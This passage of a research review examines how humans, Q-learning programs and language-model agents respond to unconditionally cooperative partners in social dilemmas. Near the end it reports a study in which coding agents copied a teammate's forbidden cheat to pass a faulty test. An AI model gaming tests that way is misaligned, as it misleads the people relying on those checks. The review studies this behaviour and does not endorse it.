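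At 0.85, however, the maximizer always opened with cooperation, and people still cooperated with it less than with one another. They averaged 87 points against it, compared with 70 against each other, while the maximizer averaged 56. The 31-point gap between people and the maximizer means that people defected while it cooperated in at least a quarter of rounds. This is the closest case here to a disclosed machine that tolerates exploitation.

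*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of what people believed their partner was from the effect of how the partner behaved. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and were told which it was, but for half the partners this information was false. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes long runs of defection. Whatever they had been told, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the belief was correct. Bots therefore drew more cooperation than real people when they were presented as human, but lost the whole advantage when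 participants were told they were bots.

Some of that penalty may have come from the bot's own responses. When its partner defects, the algorithm lowers its expectations and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell further when people knew it was a bot. An unconditional cooperator would not have reacted this way, so the penalty for revealing one could be smaller. It could also be larger, because an unconditional cooperator would keep cooperating with people who exploited it.

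In both experiments, the label made less difference at the start. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a significant effect only from the second round on. In the experiment by Blonski and colleagues, more than half of participants opened their first game with cooperation against every kind of opponent, and the gap in cooperation between kinds of opponent then widened. People seem willing to cooperate with a machine at first but quicker to stop than with a person.

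Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that they were playing a bot and that the data suggested they would do better by treating it like a human. They behaved almost exactly like those who received no advice.

### What onlookers think

A player who defects against a bot may also worry less about reputation. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which a helper could split some money with a beneficiary who had none. A third player could pay to punish a helper who refused, and a fourth then decided how much money to entrust to the helper or the punisher. Everyone knew which players were bots.

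People shared with 86% of human beneficiaries and 59% of bots. Third players punished 48% of those who refused to share with a human, but only 27% of those who refused to share with a bot. Sharing with a human raised trust in the helper by 54 percentage points, compared with 36 for sharing with a bot. People therefore stood to lose less money and reputation by being selfish towards a bot.

The same experiment suggests that a cooperator sets a weaker example when people know it is a machine. A bot that shared with a human gained 45 points of trust, against 54 for a person who did the same. Participants explaining their decisions were also less likely to see meaning in a bot's generosity than in a person's. That makes sense if people cooperate partly because another person's cooperation shows them what others think is right, since a bot's cooperation shows only how it was programmed.

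Makovi and colleagues then told people that most participants in a similar study thought helpers should share. In one study, this increased the trust that bots gained by sharing, from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect on the trust that people gained by sharing with bots. In another, it increased the trust that people gained by sharing with bots, from 37 to 46, but had no clear effect for bots that shared. Both studies analysed only participants who believed the message. Telling people about the norm may therefore narrow the gap between humans and machines, but the evidence is patchy.

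### Talking to the machine

Participants in these experiments could not speak to their partner, but Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people chat with GPT-5.2, a large language model. In their laboratory experiment, 234 participants played seven games, each with a 0.8 probability of continuing after every round. Those who faced the model knew that their partner was a model.

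Without chat, participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. Chatting with it once before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When people played and chatted before every round with another person, they cooperated about 8 points less than with the model, but this gap was only marginally significant and had faded by the last three games.

Communication therefore appears to stop people from cooperating less with a machine than with another person. But the experiment has no group of people playing one another without chat, so it cannot show that they cooperated less with the machine to begin with. The two groups that chatted with the model were also at a different university from the other two, and their conversations could last 120 seconds before each round, compared with only 40 for those between people. The change of university could explain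 the difference of 8 points, but probably not the rise of 35.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people were using. With chat before every round, 40% of participants facing the model appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15% of those facing a person. Tit-for-tat fell from 40% with a person to zero with the model. Many of the apparent unconditional cooperators may have been reciprocators, because the model almost always opened with cooperation and rarely defected first, so most participants never had to show whether they would retaliate. The Bayesian calculation has the same problem, and it makes these estimates weak evidence that participants were unwilling to exploit the model. Exploiting it would also have lowered a participant's payoff, since the model mostly played tit-for-tat and punished defections for longer than people did.

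### Comparisons nobody has made

No experiment appears to have told people what share of their partners always cooperate and then varied that share. Nor does any appear to have compared informed and uninformed groups facing the same share. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* comes close to the second comparison, because only some participants received a hint about the computer's strategy. But the computers reciprocated rather than always cooperating, and each participant faced one partner at a time.

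The recognition argument is also untested. Testing it would require a population in which participants can identify the unconditional cooperators, and a separate measure of how they treat everyone else. Harrell and Traeger had people play a program that always cooperated, but even the participants who knew it was a bot had to discover its strategy. Duffy and colleagues disclosed the strategy, but it was grim trigger, which cooperates only until the other player defects.

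As a rough guess from existing results, players who know that their partner will cooperate would probably cooperate much more often if that partner is a human than if it is a machine. When people knew that a machine had cooperated or was about to, and they had little or nothing to fear from defecting, between 10% and 34% cooperated in return. With a human partner who had already cooperated, the figures were 43% and 75%.

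### Is it acceptable to hide them?

If people cooperate less when they know they are dealing with a bot, designers have a reason to let it pass as human. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that paused and said "um" as people do, and critics called it deceitful. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, responding in Nature Middle East (2019) to the results of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, hoped people would have a right to know that they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also warned that pursuing efficiency can sacrifice the benefits of dealing with another person, which are difficult to measure.

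Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that hiding a bot without people's agreement would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing itself. They suggest that people could instead agree in advance to a general policy that allows hidden bots in certain settings. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, where the jury chooses not to know who is playing in order to judge better. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because a screen makes auditions fairer as well as more efficient, whereas hiding a bot improves efficiency but sacrifices some respect for people.

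The policy also has a practical problem. People who have agreed to it know that hidden bots exist, whereas the participants who cooperated with disguised bots believed they were playing a person. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who are unsure whether a partner is human may start to treat other humans more exploitatively. If half of all partners were hidden bots, everyone knew it, and people responded with the average of the two cooperation rates from the prisoner's dilemma above, they would cooperate with everyone about 42% of the time. Cooperation with bots would rise by about 7 percentage points, and cooperation with real people would fall by the same amount.

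Karpus and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to take advantage of AI if companies and legislators advertise that it will always be benevolent. But players can be told that they are playing with a machine without being promised that it will always cooperate. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people were told that they were playing with an AI model. The model retaliated when they defected, and those who could talk to it cooperated in more than four rounds out of five.

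## How do learning programs and language models respond?

The ordinary players can be programs as well as people. Some programs learn only from their own payoffs. Language models start with tendencies learned from human writing and later training, and may or may not adjust to the partners they meet.

### How Q-learning works

Many studies of learning programs in the prisoner's dilemma use Q-learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Q-learning with imitation because a Q-learner responds only to the results of its own actions.

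The program keeps a table of Q-values. Each one estimates how much the program will earn from now on if it takes a certain action in a certain situation, called a state. In every round, the program:

1. takes the action with the higher Q-value in the current state or, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random;
2. receives its payoff;
3. changes the Q-value of the action it took to

(1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the next state).

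The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0 and the Q-value of defecting is 1. If the program defects against a cooperator in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it gets 3, and the value rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If it defects again and the next partner also defects, it gets nothing, and the value falls to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

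### Learners without memory

A learner without memory has only one state. If its partners are drawn at random, its action doesn't affect how its next partner behaves, so expected future rewards add the same amount to both Q-values. The Q-value for defecting therefore settles above the one for cooperating by the gain from defecting, which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma. With ε = 10%, the learner ends up cooperating in 5% of encounters at every z, because it cooperates only in half of the encounters where it chooses at random.

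Some learners explore more often when the two Q-values are close, often using the noisy-choice formula from the single encounter. Learners that use this formula should therefore cooperate less in the high-greed game when unconditional cooperators are added. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) used the formula with the same payoffs but no unconditional cooperators, and its 20 randomly matched learners quickly learned to defect.

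The argument depends on the random matching. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulated two Q-learners in a fixed pair and found that they often cooperated in irregular cycles, although neither could remember a defection and so could not punish one. This is probably because both are learning at once. When both defect, both earn little, and both may return to cooperation at about the same time. An unconditional cooperator never changes, so a learner paired with one can't return to cooperation in this joint way and learns to defect.

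### Learners that remember the last round

A learner that remembers one round can discover that a partner responds to its actions. The table shows the Q-values that a learner with γ = 0.8 would eventually reach in the donation game against each kind of partner.

| Partner | Learner's last move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Either | 14 | 15 |
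| Tit-for-tat | Cooperated | 10 | 8.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defected | 7 | 5.6 |

The learner comes to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with tit-for-tat, even after a defection. But if all its Q-values start at zero and it has just defected against tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation lowers its immediate payoff by 1. It will favor cooperating only once it has learned that the state that follows is worth more than 1.25. A learner that rarely explores may therefore keep defecting for a long time, and one with γ below a third gains nothing by stopping.

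Now suppose the learner plays a series of repeated games, each with a new partner who either cooperates unconditionally or uses tit-for-tat. One round of memory is enough to treat the two differently. The learner can open with defection and keep defecting while the partner cooperates. If both defect, it cooperates from then on. Against an unconditional cooperator, this rule earns 5 more than steady cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, it earns about 2.5 less, because the learner goes through two bad rounds before both players cooperate. The rule outperforms steady cooperation once unconditional cooperators exceed about 34% of partners, compared with 25% for a player with a longer memory. At the 34% threshold, the best rule's cooperation rate drops from 100% to about 43%, and it falls further with each additional unconditional cooperator.

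A real learner might not find this rule. As Russell and colleagues note, Q-learning reaches the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough and has a suitable learning rate. That guarantee applies only if the state contains everything relevant, but here the partner's type is hidden.

Strategies that learners develop against one another can also exploit unconditional cooperators. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more than learners with standard settings in all twelve, and significantly more in eight. Learners in fixed pairs often used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but hardly ever grim trigger. Some learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round. Two learners using that strategy cooperate half the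 time. Paired with an unconditional cooperator, such a learner would never see both players defect, so it would defect in every round after the first unless it resumed learning. When learners changed partners within larger groups, this strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common.

### Fixed cooperative agents among learners

Most of the cooperative agents researchers have placed among learners are conditional. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024), some players always used tit-for-tat and the rest were Q-learners. Learners with no tit-for-tat player among their four neighbours preferred defection in every state. Those with one began to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state. The fixed rule in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) is also conditional,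 since its followers cooperate only if enough of their neighbours do.

One study does include true unconditional cooperators. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built COOPER, a learner that works out how to judge others' reputations and how to act on them, using only its payoffs from the game. Agents pass their opinions of one another to their neighbours in a network. In one test, a single COOPER agent joined nine fixed agents:

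| Number | What the fixed agents do | Unconditional cooperators? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperate with everyone | Yes |
| 2 | Defect unless the partner's reputation is high | No |
| 5 | Play tit-for-tat, but defect if the partner's reputation is too low | No |

The share of unconditional cooperators was therefore two in nine, or 22%. COOPER cooperated at a high rate with both conditional kinds and slightly less with the unconditional cooperators. Song and colleagues explain that it exploited them only a little because news of a defection spreads, and the other seven agents react to a bad reputation. Exploiting unconditional cooperators, who never retaliate, can thus still hurt the exploiter if others hear about it. The test used only this mixture, so it does not show how COOPER would respond to a larger share of unconditional cooperators.

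In another test, all nine fixed agents defected unless their partner's reputation was high. On their own, such agents all defect. COOPER learned to cooperate until its reputation was high enough for them to cooperate with it, and when it held a central position, they began to cooperate with one another too. An unconditional cooperator would earn a good reputation in the same way, so adding just one could probably have the same effect.

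Reputation does not always have this effect. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simple Q-learners settled on poor outcomes until the researchers found ways to steer them toward better ones.

### Learners that choose their partners

Russell and colleagues also let their 20 learners leave a partner after any round and take a new one at random. None of the learners had a fixed strategy. Cooperation rose to about 75% after millions of practice games. The learners defected in the first round with a new partner, usually stayed, and then cooperated, either unconditionally or by tit-for-tat. Many also learned to leave a partner who defected after the first round. A learner that always cooperates after the first round but leaves defectors is still a conditional cooperator, because defectors lose a cooperating partner.

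Newcomers' defection helps keep these partnerships together, since anyone who leaves faces another bad first round. Adding unconditional cooperators could weaken this deterrent. With the study's payoffs, a player who defects and leaves after every round earns an average of 1 + 4q per round, where q is the chance that a new partner opens with cooperation. Each player in a settled cooperative partnership earns 3 per round, so defecting and leaving earns more once q is above 50%. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding unconditional cooperators breaks up partnerships in this way.

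### Language models in a single encounter

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximize its own points. In single encounters, five of the six defected almost every time. The sixth, GPT-4o, was the oldest and cooperated about half the time in most of the games. If a model defects regardless of what it expects the other player to do, adding unconditional cooperators leaves its cooperation at zero, as it would for a perfectly self-interested player.

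Other models hardly respond because they almost always cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 29% with changing partners. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, and a Gemma model dropped only from 93% to 88%. A model this cooperative could serve as an unconditional cooperator, but when it is an ordinary player, others can hardly raise its cooperation further.

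Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if more successful models became more common, as they might if users switched to whichever model earned most. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what each player earns if all defect and 1 is what each earns if all cooperate.

| Setting | All six models equally common | After successful models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.07 | 0.02 |
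| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single encounters, GPT-4o lost ground because others exploited it. In the other three settings, the models that reliably cooperated did better, and cooperation rose to between 90% and 100%. The models that occasionally defected lost ground there, and GPT-4o, which was one of them, again did worst. Whether a cooperative model survives competition therefore depends on whether its partners have a reason to return its cooperation. None of the six models was a fixed unconditional cooperator, which would stay in the population however little it earned.

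Models cooperated much less when they met changing partners whose records they could see. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. This looks like exploitation of known cooperators, but models may cooperate more with anyone at the start, which is when most partners without a record appear.

### More generous partners, smaller contributions

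No 2026 experiment appears to have varied the share of always-cooperating agents among language models in a prisoner's dilemma. The closest, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), used a different game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units towards a common target of 120, which is 20 per player if shared equally. If the group misses the target, everyone risks losing whatever they kept.

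In one design, a model played with five programs that contributed the same amount every time. The table shows its average total contribution.

| Model | With copies of itself | With five who never contribute | With five who always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
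| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Five programs that always contribute 4 reach the target by themselves after six rounds, so a self-interested player should contribute nothing. Every model contributed something, but the first three contributed much less than usual. Grok kept contributing large amounts even after the target was secured.

Huynh and colleagues then varied the share of heavy contributors by giving Grok, which contributed heavily, between one and five of the six seats, making up 20% to 100% of another model's partners. Most models contributed less as the number of Grok seats rose. With five Groks, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units, and Claude's and Gemini's contributions also fell below 20. Qwen's contributions did not decline.

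In this range, adding cooperators reduces cooperation among the others, as it can in the snowdrift game, where one player's contribution replaces another's. Claude and Gemini stopped contributing mainly because the group had reached its target sooner. In a prisoner's dilemma, one partner's cooperation never makes another's worthless. Grok was not strictly an unconditional contributor, because it was free to react to the others.

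A generous player could still help a group reach its target without changing anyone else's behaviour. Groups of six Qwen players almost always missed the target, because each player contributed 2 per round for the first nine rounds and usually nothing in the last. Replacing one of them with Grok was enough for most groups to reach it.

### Cooperating neighbours and altruistic groups

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed language models in the positions that people had held in an earlier prisoner's dilemma on a network. Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation rate, cooperating 29% of the time on a grid, compared with 37% for people. But it responded differently to its neighbours, and its cooperation often changed more steeply than people's with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated.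 On the grid, after it had defected, its cooperation changed in the opposite direction from people's as that share rose.

If agents respond steeply to the level of cooperation, many of them switch at about the same level, which makes a sudden jump more likely by the threshold argument from the single encounter. So a critical mass measured in language models might not exist among people, even if both groups cooperate equally often without added cooperators.

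In the same study, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the models with agents that cooperated or defected at random. They report cooperation for the whole network, including the random agents, so their results do not show whether the remaining models became more cooperative.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared groups of language-model agents that fished from a shared lake. The groups were all altruistic, half altruistic and half selfish, or all selfish. Altruistic agents started with instructions such as preserving the lake for future generations, and selfish agents with instructions such as maximizing their catch. When fish bred slowly, larger models sustained the lake longer if they started as altruists, while smaller models soon failed whatever their instructions. When fish bred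 quickly, smaller models often lasted longer if they started selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved.

The mix of altruists and selfish agents explained only about 2% of the variation in survival time. The choice of model explained 6% when fish bred slowly and 28% when they bred quickly. The study provides little evidence about how unconditional cooperators affect others, because its altruists could change their behaviour and survival time does not show whether the selfish agents were more restrained in mixed groups.

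### Do language models copy one another?

Models of imitation apply to language models only if some process works like copying. An agent might copy what it sees other agents do, or users might replace their model with one that earned more.

There is strong evidence that agents can copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents had to write code that passed a faulty test. They could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In teams running GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when it was marked as rejected, though many still did. They resemble imitators who prefer successful behaviour but sometimes copy failures.

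Models differed sharply in how often they copied cheating they had seen accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The models that did copy needed few examples. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and seeing three raised it to 94%.

Vaid's largest experiment also contained something like unconditional cooperators. Each network of 256 agents included one that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Three rounds after the first cheats spread, 30% of the other agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they warned that the test was faulty. Every network had honest agents, so the effect of their example alone is unknown. A separate experiment suggests that their example could increase cheating. When agents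 saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. An exploited cooperator might discourage others from cooperating in the same way, because they can see how badly it does.

However, copying a cheat differs from copying cooperation. The cheat showed agents how to solve a problem that honest code could not solve, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma already knows how to cooperate and loses money by doing so. Copying may also have little to do with success. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that language models copied others 77% of the time in a group search task, while people did so 54% of the time, but the models that copied more earned only slightly more. If models copied as indiscriminately in a prisoner's dilemma, selection would be weak, and a few unconditional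 cooperators could have a large effect.

Gupta and colleagues' groups of agents lasted about 16 rounds on average when they had no information about their peers and no shared rule. Seeing peers' results raised the average to only about 18 rounds, while voting on a common rule raised it to 27.

The second kind of copying, by users, is so far an assumption. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users copy whichever set-up earns most, and large groups drift towards poor collective outcomes. Huynh and colleagues made a similar calculation, in which copying in a population of six favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than the others in its group. At a 90% risk of losing everything, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini at moderate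 and high risk, and Gemini's groups always reached the target.

In their simulations, a user comparing two models whose earnings differ by 5 units picks the higher-earning one more than 99% of the time. If defectors had a 5-unit advantage in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators would have to make up about 99% of the population before the remaining users all chose cooperative models. Price, habit and what else a model can do also influence real users, which would weaken selection and lower the share of unconditional cooperators required.
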